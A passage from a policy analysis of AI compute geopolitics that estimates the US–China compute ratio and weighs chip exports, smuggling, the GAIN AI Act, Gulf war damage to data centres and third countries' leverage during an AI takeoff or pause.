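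The Chinese share, *c*, has better evidence behind it, though still not much. At the start of 2026 the world had about 15 million H100-equivalents, so the 18% came to about 2.7 million. The reported deals add up as follows:

Megaspeed's imports: 224,000 H100-equivalents

ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia: 83,000

Other known deals in Indonesia and Norway: 26,000

Total: 333,000, or about 12% of 2.7 million

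This may be too high, because it assumes that Alibaba used every chip Megaspeed imported, that ByteDance's cluster is complete and that ByteDance went ahead with a rental in Indonesia that it was only considering. But it also leaves out unreported contracts. The industry estimate that half of Malaysia's capacity serves the Chinese market gives a higher ceiling. If every data centre operating there at the end of 2025 had held only AI chips, half of those chips would have come to about 550,000 H100-equivalents, or 20% of the third-country total. For rentals, a range of 0% to 12% seems reasonable, with an assumed middle of 5%.

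Smuggled chips are also leakage, but they count toward China's own total. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's compute, or 3.3 percentage points of its 10% share. Its range of 290,000 to 1.6 million would be 1.5 to 8.1 points. If the 10% includes smuggling at the median, China's true share could be about 8% to 15%, with an equal and opposite change in the third-country share.

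With every input at its middle value, the ratio is:

(72 + 0.5 × 18) ÷ (10 + 0.05 × 18) = 81 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 7.4

Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input | Range | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| American share of third-country compute | 20% to 80% | 6.9 to 7.9 |
| Chinese share, through rentals | 0% to 12% | 8.1 to 6.7 |
| Chips smuggled into China | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 9.0 to 5.1 |

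The number of smuggled chips affects the ratio most. Varying it across its range moves the ratio by almost four points, compared with one point for the American share, even though the range for the American share covers most possible values. These figures are rough because the smuggling estimate runs only to the end of 2025, while the world shares are from October 2026. If Epoch AI's 10% leaves out smuggled chips, China has more compute than the calculation includes, and every ratio in the table is too high. Neither problem is likely to reverse the ranking of the inputs.

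The same arithmetic puts individual projects in proportion. To restore the ratio after ByteDance gained 83,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, the American side would need about 7.4 times as many:

83,000 × 7.4 ≈ 610,000 H100-equivalents

That is nearly a third of what Epoch AI expects the finished Stargate UAE to contain. Stargate would have about 1.2% of world compute in early 2028. If the blocs' shares were unchanged by then, moving Stargate from neutral to American would raise the US–China ratio only from 7.2 to about 7.3, while losing it to Chinese users would cut the ratio to 6.4. The ratio therefore depends more on whether Chinese developers can use Stargate's compute than on whether the UAE is "in the American camp", which much of the commentary on the Gulf discusses.

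The campus is large, although its effect on the ratio is small. It is projected to have 2 million H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as China had in total at the end of 2025. An American laboratory with exclusive use of it would have noticeably more computing power.

### Would the chips otherwise run in the United States?

The calculation so far takes the distribution of the world's chips as given. A government deciding whether to allow an export also has to ask where the chips would otherwise go. This is the question of additionality: whether a foreign data centre adds to the compute available to the American side or only moves it.

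The answer depends on whether chips or American sites, with their electricity and permits, are in shorter supply. Let *s* be the fraction of exported chips that would otherwise have been working in the United States. Exporting one unit of compute then has these effects:

Change in the US bloc = a − s

Change in the Chinese bloc = c

The export raises the ratio between the blocs only if the American gain is more than the Chinese gain multiplied by the current ratio:

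a − s > c × 7.4

If American companies use 80% of a campus's compute and Chinese companies use 5%, the right-hand side is 0.37, so the export improves the ratio only if *s* is below 0.43. If half of the chips would otherwise have run in the United States (*s* = 0.5), the American side gains 30 units for every 100 exported and China gains 5, but the ratio still falls. If Chinese use rises to 10%, *s* has to be below 0.06. If every chip would otherwise have run in the United States, no export can improve the ratio, because *a* cannot exceed 1.

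The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that chips are the tighter constraint. CNAS and Epoch AI both describe a continuing shortage, which affects even Indian buyers, who need no American licence. The shortage goes back to at least late 2024, when Nvidia's Blackwell line was booked up about 12 months ahead, according to *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

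American data centres also seem to be getting harder to build. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) describes communities across the country turning against them, and technology companies promising to take fewer subsidies, be less secretive or pay more to the places that accept them. In November 2026, anger over data centres and electricity prices helped elect a wave of Democrats who had pledged to restrain the industry. On 19 November the Senate passed a bipartisan bill that would speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, and make data centres pay for their energy and for upgrades to the larger grid. The bill still had to pass the House. Even if it becomes law, power stations that get their permits faster in 2027 will not be running in time to supply chips delivered that year.

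The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, by Epoch AI's count, compared with 72% for everything acquired since 2022. It should be falling if these obstacles were already forcing large numbers of chips abroad. This is the best single piece of evidence that American buyers can still house most of the chips they get, but Epoch AI counts chips as companies acquire them, and some may be waiting for power. The figures also predate the November elections.

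Foreign sites also face delays. Even before the war with Iran, the UAE could connect a data centre only slightly faster than the United States. Humain is still borrowing to build its grid connections, and Johor has been turning down applicants over water and power.

For chips shipped in 2026, *s* is therefore probably closer to 1 than to 0, and most exports to the four countries leave the American side with less compute. The case for exporting to the Gulf is stronger over a longer period. Emirati and Saudi orders give manufacturers a reason to expand, and once new factories open, those orders may pay for chips that would not otherwise exist. Factories take years to build, though, while American opposition to data centres could tighten the other constraint sooner. Displacement matters much more for a reader who expects a takeoff in 2027 than for one who expects it in 2032.

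### Trump's threat of a "tremendous tax"

On 20 November 2026 President Trump told a White House news conference that American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. According to Daly and Cooper, his reason was that "China will take all of them". He gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials.

Trump's wording left some doubt about whether he meant a ban. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside*, quotes him as saying first that the government would not let companies build abroad, and then that they could but would pay for it. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) notes that he named no legal authority for the tax, and that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle already have data centres overseas.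 No tax or order appears to have followed by early December. It was a spoken threat of a financial penalty, and a new tax would normally need an act of Congress. The administration could act faster through export controls, for example by ending the exemptions American companies now have.

Those exemptions make the threat hard to reconcile with the government's other policies. The Bureau of Industry and Security had put the latest exemption, for Malaysia and four other countries, into force only a day earlier. The Commerce Department was also still promoting exports of complete American AI systems. The threatened tax would penalize American companies for owning compute in third countries, which another policy rewards them for doing.

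The effect of such a tax would depend on whether foreign sites add to total computing power or use chips that would otherwise be installed in the United States. If chips are scarce, a company that cancelled a site in Johor would probably install them at home. The American side would then have full rather than partial use of them, and Chinese customers would lose a possible source of computing power. If American sites are scarce, the chips would wait in a warehouse or go to someone else, so towns' refusal to host new data centres makes it harder to close off foreign sites. Trump seemed aware of that difficulty, since he used the same news conference to urge communities to accept data centres and make the developers pay.

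The effect of a tax on builders also depends on who counts as the builder. Google owns its project at Visakhapatnam and would be an obvious target. In Abu Dhabi, G42 is building and paying for Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate, so the tax might not apply to it. American companies could respond by renting from G42, Humain or Reliance instead of building. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that uncertainty about American policy could give Gulf technology companies an edge. American developers might then use as much foreign compute as before but own less of it, which would weaken Washington's legal control over the chips. That would be an odd result if the aim is to keep Chinese companies out, because Washington can most easily instruct American owners.

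### The GAIN AI Act

Congress has considered a more direct answer to the shortage of chips. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would make chip companies offer certain chips to American buyers before selling them abroad. In October 2025 the Senate passed a version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), that included the measure, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December, and it is not law.

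The Congressional Record (2025) has the amendment as Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren submitted it that September. For the sales it covered, a company would have had to publish the price and quantity of the proposed deal, give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips on the same terms, and prefer any who did. It would also have had to certify that:

- it had no backlog of American orders for the same or a comparable chip
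- it could not foresee the sale causing such a backlog or taking production capacity from American buyers
- it was not offering foreigners better prices or terms than Americans

BIS would have had to deny any application without this certificate. The definition of a covered chip was based partly on memory speed, so it would have included the H20, whose processing performance is too low to trigger the ordinary controls.

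The bill, known for putting American buyers first, gave them a right of first refusal only over sales to arms-embargoed countries and "countries of concern". The latter were countries that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed country. For most other destinations, the amendment required a licence but gave Americans no prior claim. Countries in group A:5, which includes India and now the UAE, the first Arab country to join it (Ata 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*), could be exempt even from the licence requirement. Under the September 2025 text, an American company would therefore have had no priority over an Indian buyer, nor over an Emirati one today. Saudi Arabia and Malaysia would have been affected more, but the right of first refusal would have applied to them only after an adverse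 intelligence finding.

The politics followed commercial interests. The Senate passed the whole defence bill, including the chip measure, by 77 to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version had no equivalent measure, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025), which lists Microsoft among the supporters and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association among the opponents. TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* reports that Amazon also supported the measure and the White House lobbied against it. Microsoft and Amazon buy chips and would have gained priority, while Nvidia would have lost some freedom to choose its customers. Nvidia argued that the bill was unnecessary because the company would never deprive American buyers. If so,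 the certificate would have meant little more for Nvidia than paperwork and delay.

CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argues that the bill would revive key features of the AI Diffusion Rule. The comparison fits the wide licence requirement, but the amendment had no country caps and treated India much better than the Diffusion Rule did. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) expects the bill to speed up China's own AI efforts and to stop American chipmakers from getting fair market prices. It recommends that the government expand clean energy for AI instead. That is a sensible priority if electricity is the bottleneck, but it won't help laboratories that are waiting for chips.

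A right of first refusal would have tested additionality sale by sale, a benefit neither side emphasized. If American buyers passed up a shipment at the offered price, the chips were probably not needed at home and exporting them displaced nothing. Large buyers could have distorted the results by buying chips they lacked the electricity to run, to keep them from competitors. Even so, the test would have produced better evidence about *s* than anyone has now.

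Since then, the administration has adopted part of the idea for China alone, through the certificate that exporters of H200-class chips have needed since January 2026. In practice, few sales of these chips to China remain over which American buyers could be given priority. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, although it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. American buyers now compete for the best chips mainly with one another and with buyers in third countries, where GAIN's right of first refusal would mostly not have applied.

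Congress has meanwhile moved on to measures other than GAIN. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that legislators put three other export-control bills into the following year's defence bill in July 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal says Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to join the final package, on which Congress still has to vote.

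| Bill | What it would do | Part of the sum it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese remote access to chips in foreign data centres | China's own total and Chinese rentals |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Smuggling |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron | China's own total |

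All three bills target the Chinese side of the US–China compute ratio, where each chip seems to matter most based on the arithmetic. None would give American buyers first claim on chips bound for the Gulf or India.

Nvidia is tightening its own checks too. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. Previously, customers could choose whether to install it. If auditors can use the data, they could narrow the range of estimates for smuggling, which is the widest of any component in the total. Like other location checks, the software would reveal much less about rentals.

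## Who could use the compute during an AI takeoff

A takeoff lasting months would run mostly on chips already installed, which export controls barely affect. Control over a third country's compute would then depend on who could stop, redirect or take over its data centres.

### New chips and installed chips

The chips a country receives each year are a flow, and the chips it has installed are a stock. Suppose a host country has 1 million of the world's 50 million H100-equivalents, and Washington then stops all deliveries to it while the world total doubles every year.

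| Time since the cut-off | World total | Host's compute | Host's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 million | 1 million | 2.0% |
| 6 months | 71 million | 1 million | 1.4% |
| 1 year | 100 million | 1 million | 1.0% |
| 2 years | 200 million | 1 million | 0.5% |
| 3 years | 400 million | 1 million | 0.25% |

The host's share halves each year, but its chips still run. Some would break down, though probably not many. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported roughly 200 interruptions from faulty chips or chip memory in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the yearly loss would have been:

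200 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 8%

On that pessimistic assumption, the host would still have about 780,000 of its million H100-equivalents after three years.

If chips were withheld from the host, the share it lost would depend on how fast everyone else was building. At the growth rate since 2022, 3.3-fold a year, the host would lose 70% of its share in a year. Europe 2031 projects that growth will slow to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, and at that rate the host would lose only 20%. Withholding chips is therefore a weaker threat when growth is slow, and a weak one at any of these rates if the contest lasts only six months.

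Installed chips can also do more work as models improve. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expects the best model to shrink from about 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming far more capable. A smaller model needs less computation for each word it produces, so a host that received no new chips could still get several times as much work from its old ones if it could obtain the new models. In a takeoff, Washington might therefore gain more by withholding models than chips.

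### What each government could do, and how fast

The times below are rough estimates for a government that has already decided to act.

| Measure | Earliest effect | Effect on running chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington** | | |
| Refuse licences or limit chip supply | Months to years | None at first |
| Stop spare parts and software support | Weeks to years | Slow decline |
| Block access to American models | Minutes to days | The chips run other models |
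| Order American operators to close accounts or leave | Days | The chips stand idle until someone takes over |
| **Host government** | | |
| Cut the power | Minutes | The chips stop |
| Seize the site | Days | The host gets the hardware but needs people to run it |
| Change the tenants | Days at a state-run cloud; otherwise when leases end | The chips work for someone else |
| Refuse permits | Months to years | None; the next building is delayed |
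| Raise taxes or withdraw finance | Months to years | None at first |

Most of the fast measures stop someone from using the chips. Giving the chips to a new user takes longer, unless that user already has staff and software on the site. An American company running a data centre in Johor could move capacity from its customers to its own researchers within days, but Washington could not do the same with a cluster run by Humain.

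Washington can act fastest through American operators. US sanctions law lets the president forbid American companies to serve a named foreign customer. Microsoft's suspension of Nayara in India shows how suddenly a customer can lose service, though European sanctions prompted it. The Defense Production Act also lets the president require companies to put certain orders first, but it is uncertain how far that power would apply to a foreign-owned cluster in Abu Dhabi.

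Control over the hardware is weaker. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. Software already installed on them would usually keep working. Without updates and spare parts, a site would become less reliable and easier to hack, but only over a year or more. American developers can block a foreign customer from models that the developers run themselves, but no one can recall an open-weight model that the customer has already downloaded.

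A host country can cut off the electricity at once, but then it can't use the compute either. It might do so for domestic reasons if a campus as large as Abu Dhabi's strained the grid. Seizing the site would keep the chips available, but the operator could delete its models and encryption keys before the police reached the machines, and the host would need engineers to restart the cluster. A government could seize a site only once, because it could expect no more deliveries from Nvidia afterwards.

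Investing in a laboratory gives the Gulf states some influence over it. In *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, Lee (2026) reports that OpenAI signed several agreements with Abu Dhabi, and that regional funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Even the whole round would equal less than 5% of the roughly $670 billion that the Carnegie Endowment expects the biggest American technology companies to spend on compute clusters in 2026. Investors can't withdraw money once a laboratory has spent it on chips, though they can refuse to fund the next cluster.

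### Research at home, customers abroad

A site that trains frontier models or automates AI research holds a developer's most valuable secrets: unreleased model weights, training methods and the results of experiments. Serving customers also requires weights, but a developer can serve a smaller or older model abroad and keep its best one at home, so it needs to trust the foreign site less.

The leading laboratories' models already run abroad. By 2025 Amazon was serving Anthropic's Claude from Mumbai, and Microsoft was serving OpenAI's models from India and the UAE. The laboratories don't appear to publish how much of their research, if any, takes place outside the United States. OpenAI's largest foreign plan was less firm than its announcement suggested. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* relays a Wall Street Journal report that, by September 2026, no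 one had signed a lease for the one-fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus that OpenAI was expected to take.

Their published security requirements suggest why research might stay at home. When Anthropic raised its security standard in May 2025, it described more than 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights. A 10-trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes up 5 terabytes, which gives these copying times:

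At 10 gigabits per second: about 67 minutes

At 10 megabits per second: about 46 days

The slower rate gives security staff time to notice a theft over the network. It doesn't help against soldiers who remove the storage drives, and Anthropic did not design its standard to stop a state that targeted the company specifically. OpenAI argued in 2024 for chips that keep weights encrypted until they are used. Such chips would make a foreign site safer, though a host government that held the hardware could spend months looking for a weakness.

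Dean estimates how a leading AI company would divide its compute as it automated its own research. He calls this part of the forecast exploratory.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
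| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In the last column the company has about 15 million H100-equivalents:

15 million × 13% ≈ 2 million for customers

Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to have about 2 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, roughly what the company would use to serve all of its customers. On these figures, moving those customers to the finished cluster could free the same amount of compute in the United States, raising the compute available for everything else by about 15%. The same move in 2026 would have raised it by almost 40%, because customers took up a larger share. Foreign sites are therefore most useful for freeing compute before a takeoff. Once a takeoff begins, a company can get more research compute by serving fewer customers, which requires no one's permission. The gain also depends on the foreign chips being additional to those the company could have run at home.

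A foreign cluster could do much more if a laboratory were willing to run its best model there. Dean expects 6% of the leading company's compute, about 1 million H100-equivalents of specialised chips, to run several hundred thousand AI researchers at many times human speed. Stargate UAE would have twice as much processing power, though its memory would be slower relative to that power. A laboratory that moved its weights there would gain a second research workforce, but the host government might be able to get access to the weights.

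### War damage in the Gulf

The war with Iran disabled Gulf data centres faster than most of the measures in the table could. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* (Tom's Hardware) reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline, and that the Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. Kahn (2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments.

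A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, taking Amazon's whole region there offline. Iran and the United States announced a deal in mid-June, but MEED's *Iran and US break peace deal and resume Gulf attacks* (2026) describes new strikes by both sides on 7 and 8 July.

On 21 July Iran claimed to have hit Amazon's site in Bahrain with a cruise missile. Bahraini officials said they had intercepted the attack, and Amazon had not confirmed any damage, according to International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026). Amazon's public dashboard showed no change in service, but that is weak evidence against damage because Amazon's Bahrain region was already offline. Five days later, Al-Monitor's *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire* (2026) reported a pause by both sides.

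The damage lasted much longer than the strikes. Amazon announced on 15 September that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. An AI developer could keep copies of its models in other countries, but it could not quickly replace the chips during a shortage. A cluster hit at the start of a short takeoff might not work again until the takeoff was over.

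The UAE has changed its data centre plans because of Iranian attacks. *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, 2026) reports that officials were considering air defences and underground buildings, as well as spreading the campus over several sites. Separate sites are harder to destroy at once but worse for training a single large model, so the new layout would suit serving customers better than frontier research.

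Undersea cables are another weak point. Cochrane wrote on 26 May, in *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet* (2026), that no cable in the Strait of Hormuz had been damaged yet. In October, Iranian security officials told Reuters, in *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026), that Iran had drawn up plans to attack cables and prevent repairs if the United States and Israel attacked again. An analyst at the research firm TeleGeography told Reuters that less than 1% of international bandwidth passes through the strait and that the Red Sea carries about 3% of global international demand. Those percentages describe the risk to the world's internet, but a data centre in Abu Dhabi depends on the UAE's own connections, including overland routes.

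If cables were cut, a training run could continue inside one site as long as its data was already there, but a cluster that serves customers abroad would be useless. Serving customers therefore needs more protection against cable cuts than training does, although it needs less protection against theft.

The danger had not passed by December. The Associated Press reported the threat on 11 October in *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). *Middle East conflict* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump ruled out a further agreement with Iran in early December. Malaysia and India are well outside this war, which gives their data centres an advantage that a comparison of electricity prices would not show.

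### Third countries in takeoff scenarios

Published scenarios give countries other than the United States and China a small and usually shrinking role. In Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*, companies in those countries own 9% of world compute in 2024 and 5% at the end of 2027, as the leading American companies buy most of the new supply. Users in those countries have a larger share, which falls from 18% to 11%, because they also rent from American clouds. In a takeoff, American companies could stop renting out that compute to free capacity for themselves.

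Dean also assumes that China used about half of what the rest of the world owned in 2024, because so much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore:

9% owned by large Chinese companies + half of 9% ≈ 14% used by China

Dean's estimate of half for the Chinese share is far above the 0% to 12% range in the ratio calculation, but the two figures measure different things. Dean includes smuggled chips and leaves out American-owned sites abroad, where Chinese use is probably lower. He also wrote in April 2025, before the controls on remote access. His estimate is therefore a reasonable warning about locally owned clouds in Southeast Asia but a poor guide to Google's site in India.

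Later work disagrees about the trend. Europe 2031 projects that the United States will have a little under 70% of world compute in 2031, China 15%, Europe 5% and everyone else about 11%. It lists gigawatt-scale announcements of 5 gigawatts in the UAE, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia and 5 in India. If developers completed all of them by 2031, the three countries would have:

13.5 gigawatts ÷ 370 gigawatts worldwide ≈ 3.6%

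According to a May 2026 draft of the Europe 2031 forecast, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, assumed that 87% of compute in 2026 was in the United States, 11% in China and only about 2% elsewhere, and that the share elsewhere would disappear by the end of the decade. The final version of the forecast omits this comparison, so it may not reflect the group's current view. If the 2% refers to where compute is located, it looks much too low next to Epoch AI's October estimate of 18% outside the two countries. The gap would be less surprising if the group had counted American-owned sites abroad as American.

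A scenario that leaves out third countries also leaves out their governments, whose decisions could matter even if these countries host only a small share of the chips.

### Would the compute join the American side?

The best argument that this compute would serve the American side is that American companies already run large sites in Malaysia and India. They could change what their chips do without moving hardware or waiting for a new licence. A host that objected would have to confront a supplier it needed for future chips, software and models. The UAE also supported Washington in the war with Iran.

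The war also weakened that argument. Nakhoul's *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (2026) reports that Gulf confidence in American protection was "deeply shaken". Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made hosting data centres a test of loyalty and then put them to military use, which turned them into targets. A Gulf government that expected Iran to respond to an American research push with missiles might restrict the work or demand far stronger defences. Getting the host government's consent is a smaller problem for the hyperscalers' sites in India and Malaysia, where the operator is American and the military danger is lower.

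Neutrality is more plausible for clusters that local companies run, such as Humain's cloud and the chips in India's national pool. Washington and the host government can each stop the other from using such a cluster, and neither can easily repurpose it alone. In a standoff, local ministries, banks and universities might keep using it.

If an American laboratory had a model that could do years of scientific work in weeks, it could offer a host government access to the model in return for use of its chips. Few governments would turn that down just to keep running their existing chatbots. Computing power in neutral countries might then end up serving the American side through a series of such deals, without any order from Washington. The laboratory would still have to decide what it was willing to risk running in those countries' data centres.

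### Would it leak to China?

Chinese developers have less compute than their American rivals, so an extra cluster is worth more to them and they may pay more for it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper that models a US–China pause in AI development, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader, and in 12 months otherwise. Anthropic similarly warns that authoritarian governments could gain control of AI's rules "on the back of American compute".

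Even with foreign rentals, China would have far less compute than the United States, so the 4.4-month figure is an extreme case. Rentals are also the easiest form of leakage to reverse, because an operator can close a tenant's account, whereas the US government cannot switch off chips smuggled into China. An open confrontation would therefore probably push the Chinese share of third-country compute towards zero.

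But a cut-off depends on someone noticing that a takeoff has begun. Dean expects leading companies to delay the release of their best models in 2027 because the models are so useful for internal research. Operators in Johor, and perhaps officials in Washington, could then keep treating Chinese tenants as ordinary customers for months. The tenants would keep every model and research result they had copied to China before the cut-off. Rentals matter most in this early period, so the licences BIS grants in 2027 could have more effect than any later emergency order.

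### A share in advanced AI

Host governments might use their position to demand something for themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that the United States and China could both gain by agreeing in advance to share power and resources after superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), since each might prefer a guaranteed 20% to a 20% chance of everything. After one of them had won, it would no longer have a reason to share. It would also have no reason to meet a host government's demands, and host governments have less power to begin with.

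Its power would be greatest over a laboratory that depended on it. Suppose that Dean's leading company had 2 of its 15 million H100-equivalents in Abu Dhabi and lost them. Its compute grows 3.4-fold a year in the forecast, so the loss would set it back by:

log(15 ÷ 13) ÷ log(3.4) ≈ 0.12 years, or about six weeks

The company would still have 87% of its compute in the meantime. It could tolerate losing six weeks if it were far ahead, but the loss would be serious if China were close behind, and a host could then bargain for more.

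Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to restrict a continent's access to AI if it owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. A single host with 1% of world compute has a weaker deterrent than a whole continent, and Washington could respond by withholding chips. Promises of future access would also be hard to enforce against a country with far better AI. A host would do better to ask for things it can hold immediately, such as shares in the laboratory, reserved capacity on its own soil, or weights installed on machines it controls. The weights would be the most valuable to the host and, for the security reasons above, the hardest for a laboratory to accept.

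### A part in slowing AI down

Hosts could also help enforce an agreement between the two powers. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* summarises the plan's timetable as a deal in 2029, a pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and a restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and training happens only in audited clusters.

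Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A treats Taiwan and other third parties as side issues when they are central to the problem. The plan aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI compute. With about 18% of it outside the United States and China, the two powers would need other countries to open almost all of that share to inspection. A host with little more than 1% of world compute, about what Stargate UAE may have in early 2028, could make the plan miss its target by refusing inspection.

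Plan A also uses third countries to host data centres that a rival power could disable. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes an arrangement in which the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and American chips need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. If the deal broke down, either power could then disable the other's compute without attacking its territory. This is meant to address the "dry tinder", the large stock of chips that would build up during a slowdown and could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement failed. No Gulf or Asian host offers anything like this today, and the United States would have to accept foreign control over the chips that now give it its lead.

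But a US–China agreement could weaken the hosts, because much of their leverage comes from each country's desire to keep the other out. If the two acted together, a host that refused inspections could not turn to China for chips after Washington cut it off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a governing council that would start with only the United States and China. The paper expects that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join later, but it favors a small membership so that the council can act quickly.

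A host country that stayed out of a US–China pause on AI development would still have its installed chips, and a developer trying to evade the pause would have good reason to rent them. The US and China could shrink the host's share of computing power by refusing to supply it with more chips, but that would take years, and *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that a secret advance catches up faster as compute grows during a pause. The two powers would have to offer the host enough to persuade it to admit inspectors, or be willing to shut down its data centres by force.
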